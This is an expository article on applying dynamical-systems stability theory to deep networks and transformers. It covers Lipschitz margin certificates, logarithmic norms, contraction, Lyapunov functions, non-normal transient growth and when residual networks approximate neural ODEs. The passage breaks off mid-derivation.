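# Dynamical systems stability tools for understanding and certifying deep networks

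## Deep networks as dynamical systems

A deep neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it by a rule whose adjustable parameters (the weights) come from training, and passes the result on. A dynamical system is a mathematical model of something that changes over time, such as a swinging pendulum or a growing population. It consists of a set of possible states and a rule that produces the next state from the present one. A network fits this description if we treat depth as time. The numbers passed between layers are then the state, and each layer is one time step.

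Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, traces this view to several papers from 2017. It appeals to researchers because mathematicians and engineers already have a precise theory of stability, which they use to determine whether a system returns to its course after a disturbance or diverges from it. Robustness researchers want to use this theory to prove that a small change to an input cannot change the output by more than a stated amount. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network and why, hope to use concepts such as attractors to describe a computation more compactly than they could by listing its neurons.

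### The residual update

Most large networks today consist of residual layers. A residual layer computes a correction to its input and adds it:

h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the hidden state that enters layer l, and f_l is the function that this layer has learned. The formula resembles something much older. A differential equation dx/dt = g(x, t) gives the velocity of a state x at every moment, and since few such equations have exact solutions, computers follow them in short steps. Euler's method, the simplest scheme, evaluates the velocity, moves in that direction for a time η, and repeats:

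x(t + η) = x(t) + η g(x(t), t)

With η = 1 the two lines have the same form. *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks* (Celledoni, Murari and colleagues, 2022) states that a residual layer whose input and output have the same dimension is exactly one explicit Euler step of a differential equation. A whole trained network need not follow any smooth curve, though, because ordinary training doesn't require the small steps that a solver uses. A later section covers when the analogy holds, but many of the tools don't depend on it because they apply directly to the discrete update.

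### State, trajectory, Jacobian and attractor in one dimension

Suppose the state is a single number u with velocity −λu, so that it decays towards zero. Euler's method gives

u_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ) u_t

Let ηλ = 0.5. Starting from 8, the state moves to 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. This sequence is the trajectory. The state 0 is a fixed point, since the update leaves it unchanged, and it is also an attractor, since nearby trajectories approach it (here all trajectories do). If a second run starts at 8.2, the initial gap of 0.2 between the runs halves at every step because the derivative of the map is 0.5. In one dimension, the derivative is the Jacobian.

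If ηλ = 2.5, the factor becomes −1.5, and the state diverges, going from 8 to −12 to 18. The solution of the differential equation still decays to zero for every positive λ, but the discrete steps converge only when ηλ is below 2, so a stable equation does not guarantee stable layers.

In many dimensions, measuring a gap requires a norm, a rule that assigns each vector a length. This section uses the 2-norm, written ‖v‖, which is straight-line length. The Jacobian becomes a matrix, and its largest singular value is the largest factor by which the map can lengthen a tiny disturbance. A fixed point of a repeated map attracts nearby points if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has absolute value below one.

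A slightly richer map shows why attractors could matter for a network that has to make a decision:

u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.25 (u_t − u_t³)

The map has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Its derivative is 1.25 at 0, so small disturbances grow there, and 0.5 at the other two, so they shrink. Every starting point between 0 and 1 converges to 1, and every starting point between −1 and 0 converges to −1. The set of starting points that converge to an attractor is called its basin. Runs that begin at 0.01 and −0.01 are in different basins and converge to different fixed points, while runs that begin at 0.5 and 0.6 both converge to 1. A very small change in the starting point can therefore change the final state near the boundary at 0, but not farther from it.

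### What a transformer layer does

Language models use a residual architecture called the transformer. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and researchers call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, with normalisation left out, as two additions:

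h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, the model computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors at the positions it can draw on (in a language model, the same position and earlier ones). The softmax function turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the state. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, which usually gives it several times as many entries, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. Before attention and before the MLP, a normalisation step typically rescales the vector to zero mean and unit variance. Some models differ from this design. In Pythia-410M,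 a small open language model, attention and the MLP take the same state as input, and the layer adds both results at once.

Each part of the network only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial token vectors plus the sum of all contributions so far. This makes contributions convenient to track in mechanistic interpretability. In stability theory, the same running sum is a trajectory whose later terms depend on earlier ones, so an early disturbance also changes what later layers add.

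Three properties of transformers limit how much of textbook stability theory applies to them. The first is their finite depth. Farid puts the usual range at 6 to about 100 layers and concludes that concepts defined by long-run behavior need finite-time versions. For example, the cubic map above, started at 0.01, reaches only 0.038 after 6 steps and 0.95 after 24, the depth of Pythia-410M. A six-layer network with these dynamics would stop long before its attractor had any visible effect.

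Each layer also has its own weights, so the update rule changes with depth, and a state that layer 5 leaves unchanged will generally change at layer 6. The strict definition of a fixed point applies to models that repeat one block, such as looped transformers, which have their own section.

Finally, the state consists of the vectors of all the tokens. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) stress this in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, because attention couples the positions and no single token's vector determines its own value at later layers. Pythia-410M has 1,024 numbers per token, so a ten-token prompt gives a state of 10,240 numbers and a one-layer Jacobian with about 105 million entries. Plots that follow one token through the layers show only part of the trajectory. Nishikawa and colleagues use "basin" for a set of whole-sequence states that lead to the same output within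 a chosen tolerance, and they say explicitly that they do not mean a basin of attraction in the classical sense.

### Attractors as units of explanation

The hope that attractors can explain a network comes from recurrent networks, which apply one learned map repeatedly as they read a sequence and so have fixed points. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) recounts the main steps. Hopfield analysed recurrent networks with attractor states in 1982. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak located the fixed points of trained networks, along with regions where the state moves slowly, and used them to explain the computation. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues explained how networks judge the sentiment of a text by approximating the dynamics near fixed points as linear. They found a line of attracting states, and the position along the line was a running tally of positive and negative words.

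A comparable result for transformers would help with a known difficulty in mechanistic explanation. Barez and colleagues note that mechanistic explanations often capture one causal pathway and miss others, and that they scale poorly to large models. A region that many trajectories enter and do not leave would be a coarser unit of explanation, and its boundary would show which changes to the input matter.

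It is much less clear whether trained transformers have such regions. According to *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), Jacobs and colleagues found that the states of a large vision transformer converge in direction with depth and partly correct disturbances along the way. They named their approach "Dynamical Interpretability". *The Geometry of Thought* reports that trajectories in language models oscillate from step to step and do not flow smoothly towards attractors. The two findings need not contradict each other, since a state can zigzag while its overall direction settles. But both are measurements of particular models, and neither demonstrates an equivalent of the sentiment tally. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) makes a more modest use of trajectories that does not require attractors. It trains a classifier on the hidden state's movement across layers to distinguish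 valid from invalid reasoning.

### The Lipschitz constant and the margin certificate

Robustness asks for less than an attractor. It is enough to know how far a disturbance can push the output. A map F is L-Lipschitz if, for all inputs x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of F, and any proved upper limit on it is a Lipschitz bound. For a smooth map defined on the whole input space, the constant equals the largest singular value of the Jacobian over all inputs. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard and impractical for large networks, but upper bounds are easy to calculate from the bounds of individual layers. These bounds multiply when maps are applied in sequence and add when their outputs are added. A residual layer therefore has a constant of at most 1 plus that of f_l. If every f_l has constant 0.5, the bound for 24 layers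 is 1.5 to the power 24, or roughly 16,800, although the true constant may be far smaller. Later sections describe ways to avoid this growth, including contraction, in which all trajectories approach each other, and Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every trajectory. Standard attention is harder to bound because it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

For a classifier, a Lipschitz bound turns into a guarantee by a short argument. The network assigns a score to each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write F(x) for the vector of scores, y for the predicted class, and M for the margin, the lead of class y over its closest rival. Add a disturbance δ to the input, and let a = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the resulting change in the scores. Since F is L-Lipschitz, ‖a‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. The lead of y over any rival j changes by a_y − a_j. This is the inner product of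 a with a vector that has +1 in place y, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead cannot shrink by more than √2 ‖a‖. The new lead is therefore at least M − √2 L‖δ‖, which stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (L√2)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave an early proof and trained networks to enlarge this radius. Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes one ordinary run of the network.

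With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is 0.5/√2, or 0.354. In the worst case, the winning score falls by 0.25 and a rival score rises by 0.25, a change of length 0.354 that closes the gap. The usual test radius for image classifiers of this kind is 36/255, or 0.141, according to *LipNeXt* (2026). The denominator is the number of brightness steps in a digital image. A disturbance of length 36/255 could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each. Certifying a radius of 0.141 with L = 1 requires a margin of 0.141 × √2, or 0.2.

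The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L. Multiplying all scores by ten makes the classifier look more confident, but it also multiplies L by ten, so the radius doesn't change. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about methods that rescale scores after training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it by comparing two networks on one image. A conventional 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, but a disturbance of length about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

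Training strongly affects how conservative the certificate is. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared certified radii with the smallest disturbances that an attack algorithm could find. In a small image classifier trained without regard to L, the layer-by-layer bound alone was too large by an estimated factor of 40, and the median certified radius was 0.012. After training for large margins relative to L, that factor fell to 1.4 and the median radius rose to 1.02. The median ratio of the smallest disturbance found to the certified radius was then 1.72. The certified radius is usually too small to be useful unless the network was trained to enlarge it.

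### Certified robust accuracy

Certified robust accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. For example, a network with L = 1 might classify four of five images correctly, with margins of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, and misclassify the fifth, with the wrong class leading by 0.6. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%. At ε = 36/255, a correctly classified image needs a margin of at least 0.2 to count, so two images count and the certified robust accuracy is 40%.

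The misclassified image has the largest radius of the five, 0.424. The argument above never used the true label, so it proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees that the model stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. On a labelled test set, the metric handles this by counting only correct predictions. In use there are no labels, so wrong predictions can't be excluded this way, and a large certified radius is no reason to believe an answer.

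The true robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which no disturbance up to ε causes an error, is as hard to compute as the Lipschitz constant. Chiron and colleagues describe two computable numbers that bound it. Certified robust accuracy is never higher than the true value, because a loose bound can miss inputs that are in fact safe, and accuracy under attack is never lower, because an attack can fail to find a disturbance that causes an error.

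### Proof and measurement

Much confusion about stability results comes from mixing up claims of different strength. A global Lipschitz bound holds for every pair of inputs, including untested ones. It depends only on the weights, so one computation is enough for every certificate.

A local bound holds for all pairs of inputs within a stated distance of one particular input. It is as rigorous as a global bound and often much tighter. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes such bounds by working out, layer by layer, how steep each neuron's response can be inside the region. With the common ReLU function, which outputs zero for all negative inputs, a neuron whose input stays negative throughout the region has slope zero there and adds nothing to the bound. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the size of the Jacobian at the centre. The bound does not apply outside the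 region, so one that covers a ball of radius 0.1 cannot certify a radius of 0.3, however large the margin.

Computing the Jacobian's norm at a thousand sampled inputs gives exact values for those inputs only. The largest is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound. Sampling can still refute a proposed bound. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises the network during training for exceeding a target constant of 0.032, but 25% of sampled pairs from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, exceeded it. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, 95% did, with a mean stretch of 0.081. The paper therefore presents its robustness as empirical and claims no certified radius. Sampling can also show how typical inputs behave, which a worst-case bound cannot. Nearly everything researchers know about the dynamics of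 large trained language models comes from such sampling.

A certificate based on a correct theorem can still be wrong if the software computes it incorrectly. Brau and colleagues point out that a standard method for computing a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes every certified radius too large. They also describe how Tobler and colleagues formally checked the software behind one family of certified networks and found errors. Because of these errors, the program could report a model as certified on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 even though attacks succeeded within that radius.

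A proof may also apply to a simplified model of the network rather than the network itself. Farid labels each link between dynamics and language models as proved, measured or conjectured, and uses "proved" for results about a model of the system. For example, the theorem that tokens cluster under attention assumes an idealised transformer whose tokens lie on a sphere and whose depth can grow without limit.

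## How stability conditions bound the spread of a disturbance

Multiplying Lipschitz constants layer by layer gives a bound that grows exponentially with depth, even for a network that damps every disturbance. Stability theory has tools that give tighter bounds. Most are easiest to state for a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) with f smooth, where x(t) and y(t) are two solutions that start close together.

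### Grönwall's inequality

Let r = ‖x − y‖ be the gap between the two solutions. It cannot grow faster than the difference between their velocities, and if f is L-Lipschitz, this difference is at most Lr. Hence dr/dt ≤ Lr. Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the growth rate into a limit on the gap itself:

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^{Lt} ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

The bound holds for every pair of starting points and requires only L. For n Euler steps of size η, the layer-by-layer product from the previous section is (1 + ηL)^n, which is at most e^{Lt} at time t = nη. Celledoni and colleagues apply the inequality to a velocity that is wrong by at most ε at every state, which gives an error in the solution of at most εt e^{Lt} after time t.

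The bound is pessimistic because the constant L measures how much two velocities differ but not the direction of the difference. The equations dx/dt = x and dx/dt = −x both have L = 1, so for both the bound at t = 5 is e^5, or about 148, times the initial gap. The gap does grow by that factor under the first equation, but under the second it shrinks to 0.0067 of its initial size, so the bound is too large by a factor of about 22,000. No bound that uses L alone can be tighter, since it must hold for both equations.

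### The one-sided Lipschitz condition and the logarithmic norm

Direction enters if we differentiate the squared gap:

½ d/dt ‖x − y‖² = ⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩

The inner product on the right is positive when the velocity difference points along the gap and widens it, and negative when it closes the gap. The function f satisfies a one-sided Lipschitz condition with constant b if, for all x and y,

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ b ‖x − y‖²

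The gap then grows by at most a factor of e^{bt}. This has the form of Grönwall's bound with b in place of L, but *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) notes that the best b is never larger than L and may be negative. In one dimension, b is an upper bound on the slope of f. The velocity −x has b = −1. The velocity −x³ gets steeper without limit, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet it satisfies the one-sided condition with b = 0.

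In many dimensions, b comes from the Jacobian. A tiny gap v obeys dv/dt = Av, where A is the Jacobian of f at the current state, and half the rate of change of ‖v‖² is vᵀAv. Every matrix splits into a symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part only rotates v, so it adds nothing to vᵀAv. The fastest possible relative growth is therefore the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part. This number is the logarithmic norm of A for the 2-norm:

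μ₂(A) = λ_max((A + Aᵀ)/2)

The best one-sided constant b for f is the largest value that μ₂ of the Jacobian takes over all states. For a general norm, the definition is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + ηA‖ − 1)/η as η shrinks to zero from above

Here I + ηA is the Jacobian of one Euler step, so μ(A) is the worst-case growth rate over a vanishingly short step. When the norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, μ(A) can be computed by adding to each diagonal entry of A the absolute values of the other entries in its row, then taking the largest sum. This requires no eigenvalue computation.

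The idea has many names. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, list eight identical or nearly identical versions of the one-sided condition that different fields found independently. The logarithmic norm is also called the matrix measure, and its 2-norm version is also called the numerical abscissa or reactivity.

For a simple neural ODE, dx/dt = σ(Wx + a), the Jacobian is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function σ at each neuron. These slopes change with the state. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes δ to be the largest value of the logarithmic norm μ₂(DW) over all slopes that σ allows, so a disturbance grows by at most a factor of e^{δT} over a flow of duration T. Checking W alone is not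 enough, because the matrix W = [[−1, 4], [−4, −1]] has logarithmic norm −1, but if the second neuron's slope falls to 0.1 while the first stays at 1, the logarithmic norm of DW is about 1.3. Finding the worst combination of slopes is an optimisation problem, and *Contractivity of Neural ODEs* (Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues, 2024) develops an algorithm for it.

### Contraction

Suppose the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian is at most −c at every state, for some c > 0. Then

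‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ e^{−ct} ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

and the system is contracting with rate c. Bullo, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2021), in *From Contraction Theory to Fixed Point Algorithms on Riemannian and Non-Euclidean Spaces*, show that the implication also runs the other way: if every pair of solutions approaches at rate c, the Jacobian condition must hold everywhere. To get from the Jacobian to pairs of states that are far apart, one joins them by a straight line and adds up the effect of the Jacobian along it. The condition therefore has to hold at all the states in between as well.

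If f does not change with time, a contracting system has exactly one equilibrium, and every solution converges to it. This convergence protects against disturbances, but a classifier also has to keep different inputs apart. With c = 0.1 and a duration of 32, the gap between any two inputs shrinks to about 4% of its initial size, whether they are two versions of one photograph or photographs of a cat and a dog. The classifier's margin can shrink along with the Lipschitz constant, so the certified radius need not grow. De Marinis and colleagues warn that requiring contraction can considerably reduce accuracy, and aim instead for a factor e^{δT} moderately above 1.

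Bounding the final gap also doesn't require contraction at every moment. When the logarithmic norm varies with time, its integral replaces bt in the exponent. For example, if a flow expands at rate 0.5 for 8 units of time and then contracts at rate 0.5 for another 8, the overall factor is 1, although the gap may have grown 55-fold by the halfway point.

Contraction is harder to establish when the parts of a system are coupled, as in models whose state consists of many token vectors, because contraction of each part separately is not enough. Davydov and Bullo give a sufficient condition based on a matrix. Each diagonal entry is the negative of one part's contraction rate, and the other entries are Lipschitz constants that limit how strongly each part affects the velocity of the others. If all eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts, the whole system contracts in a suitable norm.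 For ten parts that each contract at rate 1 and influence one another with strength s, the largest eigenvalue is −1 + 9s, so the test fails once s reaches 1/9.

### Lyapunov functions and forward-invariant sets

A system with two attractors cannot be contracting, because solutions that converge to different attractors stay apart. For example, the equation du/dt = u − u³ has attractors at −1 and 1, as does the cubic map from the previous section, which is its Euler step of size 0.25. Such systems need tools that do not compare pairs of solutions.

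A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state and never increases along a solution. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the inner product of its gradient with f, so one can check its sign at each state without solving the equation. For the cubic equation, V(u) = (u² − 1)²/4 is a Lyapunov function. Its derivative is −(u − u³), so V changes at the rate −(u − u³)², which is negative everywhere except at the three equilibria. Every solution therefore settles at an equilibrium. One cannot prove this by contraction, because contraction would imply that there is only one equilibrium.

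However, V does not measure the gap between two solutions. Solutions starting at 0.01 and −0.01 have the same value of V at every moment, yet they end up a distance of 2 apart. Contraction does bound this gap. Bullo and colleagues also show that in a contracting system, the squared distance to the equilibrium and the squared speed ‖f(x)‖² are both Lyapunov functions.

A forward-invariant set is a set of states that no solution starting inside it can leave. The states with V ≤ k form such a set for any level k, since V cannot rise above k. For a continuous flow, an interval is forward-invariant if the velocity points inward at both ends, so this case needs no Lyapunov function. The interval from 0.1 to 2 meets this condition for the cubic equation, with velocity 0.099 at the lower end and −6 at the upper end. If the sign of u is the network's decision, every solution that starts in this interval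 gives the same decision at all later times. Contraction fails near 0.1, where nearby solutions move apart, but the decision still does not change.

Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, apply this idea to classification. Their set contains all states in which the correct class has the highest score, and their Lyapunov function is 1 minus that class's lead. They point out that a solution might leave the set after a simulation ends, whereas a condition on the boundary rules this out for all time. The condition must hold on the entire boundary, so satisfying it at sampled points does not by itself prove that solutions stay in the set.

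The boundary condition is robust to a disturbance if the velocity points inward by a large enough margin. In *FI-ODE*, the input image affects the velocity throughout the flow. If a disturbance of size ε changes the velocity by at most L_f ε, and V is L_V-Lipschitz, then the rate of change of V shifts by at most L_V L_f ε. The boundary condition therefore still holds if, without the disturbance, V falls at least this fast everywhere on the boundary. In the cubic example, a disturbance that changes the velocity by less than 0.099 cannot push a state out through the lower end at 0.1. Moving that end to 0.577, where the inward velocity is greatest, raises the tolerance to 0.385, but the guarantee then covers fewer starting states.

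Invariant sets also make contraction useful in systems that contract only in some regions. On the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, the velocity u − u³ has a slope of at most −0.92 and points inward at both ends, so solutions that start there stay there and approach each other at a rate of at least 0.92. As Davydov and Bullo explain, the usual consequences of contraction apply inside any convex forward-invariant set where the Jacobian condition holds. Without invariance, two solutions might leave the contracting region before they come close together.

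### Bounded drift

So far, most of the disturbances have changed only the starting point. Rounding errors, for example, disturb a network at every layer. Let x_n be the undisturbed state and z_n the disturbed one, and suppose

x_{n+1} = F_n(x_n) and z_{n+1} = F_n(z_n) + w_n

where each layer F_n is ρ-Lipschitz and each added error w_n has length at most d. The layers may all have different weights. Subtracting the two equations and using the triangle inequality gives a rule for the gap e_n = ‖z_n − x_n‖:

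e_{n+1} ≤ ρ e_n + d

Each layer multiplies the old error by at most ρ and adds at most d. Applying the rule n times gives

e_n ≤ ρ^n e_0 + d (1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^{n−1})

For ρ < 1, the initial error fades and the sum in brackets stays below 1/(1 − ρ), so the errors added along the way contribute less than d/(1 − ρ) to the gap. With e_0 = 0, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, the gap stays under 0.1 at any depth. Raising ρ to 1.1 gives a bound of 2.0 after 32 layers and about 44 after 64. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors may partly cancel.

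At a depth of 32, the bound changes gradually near ρ = 1. It is 0.32 for ρ = 1 and 0.375 for ρ = 1.01, although it stays finite at unlimited depth only when ρ is below 1. For a finite network, the size of ρ matters more than whether it is below 1.

The same argument works with a local bound. Suppose each layer is known to shrink gaps by a factor of 0.9 only for states within 0.2 of the undisturbed trajectory. If the gap is at most 0.1 before a layer, the layer shrinks it to at most 0.09, and a new error of at most 0.01 brings it back to at most 0.1, so the disturbed state never leaves the region where the bound is valid. If the bound held only within 0.05, the errors could carry the state out of this region and the proof would fail. Such a proof applies only to the input that produced the undisturbed trajectory.

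In continuous time, the contraction rate c takes the place of 1 − ρ. Davydov and Bullo compare two runs with different external inputs, assuming that a change in the input alters the velocity by at most ℓ times the size of that change. The gap between the runs eventually stays within ℓ/c times the largest difference between the inputs, so halving c doubles the bound.

### Why eigenvalues can mislead

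Textbook stability tests often look only at eigenvalues. For a linear equation dx/dt = Ax, all solutions eventually decay if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The matrix

A = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]]

has −1 as its only eigenvalue, which suggests steady decay like e^{−t}. But its symmetric part is [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], with eigenvalues 4 and −6, so the logarithmic norm is 4 and some disturbances initially grow at rate 4.

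The solution shows where the growth comes from. A unit disturbance in the second coordinate becomes

x(t) = e^{−t} (10t, 1)

The second coordinate decays from the start, but it adds ten times its value to the first coordinate's rate of change. At t = 1 the disturbance has length 3.7, close to its peak, so a network that stopped there would show only the amplification. The disturbance doesn't fall below its initial length until t ≈ 3.6.

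Such growth is possible because A is non-normal, meaning that it has no orthogonal basis of eigenvectors (here they all lie along one line). *A Radial and Tangential Framework for Studying Transient Reactivity in Two-Dimensional Systems* (2025) stresses that neither nonlinearity nor any other complication is necessary. However, *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) points out, for models of neural circuits, that non-normality alone is not sufficient. If the entry 10 in the example were k, the logarithmic norm would be k/2 − 1, so with k = 1 the matrix would still be non-normal, but every disturbance would shrink from the start. Researchers have also measured non-normality in the Jacobians of language models.

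The logarithmic norm depends on the choice of norm, so a proof of contraction that fails in one norm can succeed in another. If the second coordinate counts ten times as much in measuring length, the matrix in the new coordinates is [[−1, 1], [0, −1]]. Its logarithmic norm is −0.5, so the system contracts in this norm. Converting back to ordinary length multiplies the bound by at most 10, so a disturbance at time t is at most 10e^{−t/2} times its initial size. The following table compares the bounds with the true worst case over all unit disturbances.

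| Quantity | t = 1 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| e^{−t}, suggested by the eigenvalues (not a bound) | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| True worst case | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| Bound from contraction in the rescaled norm | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Bound from the logarithmic 2-norm, e^{4t} | 55 | 8.9 million |
| Grönwall's bound, with L = 10.1 | 24,000 | 3.5 × 10^17 |

The logarithmic 2-norm gives the exact initial growth rate, but its bound assumes that the disturbance always points in the worst direction, when it actually turns as it grows. The eigenvalues correctly describe the long-run behavior, as *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) explains in a review of the same effect.

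Discrete layers behave similarly. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses a two-by-two update matrix to distinguish eventual decay, growth in a single step and growth that builds up over several steps. The matrix [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.8]] has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, which both indicate eventual decay. But a unit disturbance in the second coordinate grows to length 1.28 after one step and peaks at 2.71 after six steps, which matches the depth of the smallest transformers in Farid's range. The disturbance takes 22 steps to fall below its initial length.

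When weights differ between layers, each layer's eigenvalues can be misleading even about long-run behavior. Guglielmi and colleagues caution that when the Jacobian changes over time, eigenvalues with negative real parts at every moment do not guarantee stability. A similar problem occurs with discrete layers. Suppose odd layers multiply the state by [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and even layers by [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Both matrices have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so repeating either one alone would eventually shrink every disturbance. But the product of the two matrices has an eigenvalue of 4.49, and after 24 alternating layers some disturbances have grown about 66 million times. The product of the layers' norms is still a valid upper bound on this growth.

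### What discretisation loses

A point moving around a circle at one radian per unit of time has a velocity equal to its position vector turned by 90 degrees. The Jacobian is antisymmetric, the logarithmic 2-norm is 0, and the flow preserves all lengths and distances. An Euler step, however, moves along the tangent, so it always ends outside the circle. By Pythagoras, a step of size η multiplies the length by √(1 + η²). With η = 1 the factor is √2, and 32 steps multiply the length by 2^16 = 65,536. Covering the same time with 1,024 steps of size 1/32 reduces this to about 1.65, but no positive step size removes the growth. More elaborate explicit methods do not solve the problem in general. Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, recall that no explicit Runge–Kutta method, Euler's included, keeps every non-expansive flow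 non-expansive at every step size.

A contracting flow leaves some room for this error. Suppose f contracts at rate c in the 2-norm and is L-Lipschitz. Expanding the squared gap after one Euler step gives

‖x + ηf(x) − y − ηf(y)‖² = ‖x − y‖² + 2η⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ + η²‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

The middle term on the right is at most −2ηc‖x − y‖², and the last is at most η²L²‖x − y‖². The squared gap therefore changes by a factor of at most 1 − 2ηc + η²L², and the step is non-expansive if

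0 < η ≤ 2c/L²

Bullo and colleagues derive this condition and show that the bound is smallest at η = c/L², where each step multiplies the gap by at most √(1 − c²/L²). Davydov and Bullo add a converse, showing that if an Euler step of some positive size contracts, so does the flow.

The condition can require many small steps. Adding a weak pull towards the centre to the rotation, with c = 0.1, gives L² = 1.01 and limits η to 0.198, so a duration of 32 requires at least 162 steps. A network that used 32 steps of size 1 instead would multiply disturbances by about 13,000, whereas the exact flow would reduce them to 4% of their original size.

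Flows that move straight downhill on a convex function allow much larger steps. If the gradient of the function is β-Lipschitz, then f satisfies

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ −(1/β) ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

Substituting this into the expansion above shows that an Euler step is non-expansive for every η up to 2/β, even if the flow is not strictly contracting. For du/dt = −λu, this is the previous section's limit of 2 on ηλ, at which the state flips sign at each step without shrinking. For a rotation, an Euler step expands distances at any positive step size, because the inner product is always zero but the velocity difference is not. Several residual architectures build the condition η ≤ 2/β into their layers. An implicit Euler step, which uses the velocity at the end of the step, is non-expansive at any step size for these flows, but it requires solving an equation at each layer.

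Discretisation can also break forward invariance. The cubic flow cannot leave the interval from 0.1 to 2, because a continuous solution would have to cross an endpoint, and the velocity at both endpoints points inward. An Euler step can jump past an endpoint. With η = 1, the state 2 goes to 2 + 2 − 8 = −4, which is below the interval. With η = 0.25, it goes to 0.5, and the whole interval maps into itself. For a network with discrete layers, a proof of invariance has to check where every state in the set lands, because checking the velocity on the boundary is no longer enough.

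## When a residual network follows a differential equation

A theorem about a differential equation applies to a network with finitely many layers only if the network's hidden states stay close to a solution of that equation. The two updates have the same form, but that does not ensure that the states stay close. In the rotation example, Euler steps of size 1 multiplied lengths by 65,536, while the exact flow preserved them.

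### The neural ODE

In 2017, Weinan E proposed using continuous dynamical systems as machine-learning models, and Eldad Haber and Lars Ruthotto designed residual networks around stability conditions for differential equations. A year later, Chen, Rubanova, Bettencourt and Duvenaud introduced the neural ODE, which replaces the stack of layers with an equation

dx/ds = φ(x, s)

Here φ is a neural network, and s runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. A numerical solver computes the final state.

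They trained the model with the adjoint method, which saves memory. Ordinary training stores the hidden state at every layer to work out how each weight affects the error. For a 152-layer image network and a batch of 128 images, these states take about 22 GiB, compared with 220 MiB for the weights (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022, *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*). The adjoint method keeps only the final state and recovers the earlier ones by solving the equation backwards.

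Early attempts to build transformers this way did poorly. In *N-ODE Transformer*, Baier-Reinio and De Sterck (2020) trained an ordinary transformer and a neural ODE version to decide whether a string of up to six bits contains an odd number of ones. With at least eight numbers per token, the ordinary transformer reached a training accuracy of 98% or more. The neural ODE version stayed below 90% and took 2 to 10 times as long to train. But it also used the same weights at every time s, so the result does not show whether the hidden states of an ordinary transformer follow an ODE.

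### The gap between the layers and the curve

Sander and colleagues study this question for residual networks with N layers and an explicit step size:

x_{n+1} = x_n + (1/N) f(x_n, θ_n)

where θ_n stands for the weights of layer n. The extra factor did not reduce accuracy in their tests. ResNet-101, a standard 101-layer image network, reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10 with and without it.

The network defines a velocity only at the times n/N, so a comparison with an ODE requires a rule for the times in between. Sander and colleagues allow any smooth φ that agrees with layer n at time n/N. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of φ in x, and let C_N be the largest acceleration,

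C_N = max ‖∂φ/∂s + (∂φ/∂x) φ‖

During one step, the solution bends away from its tangent by at most C_N/(2N²). The gap e_n that already exists grows by a factor of at most 1 + L/N. Hence

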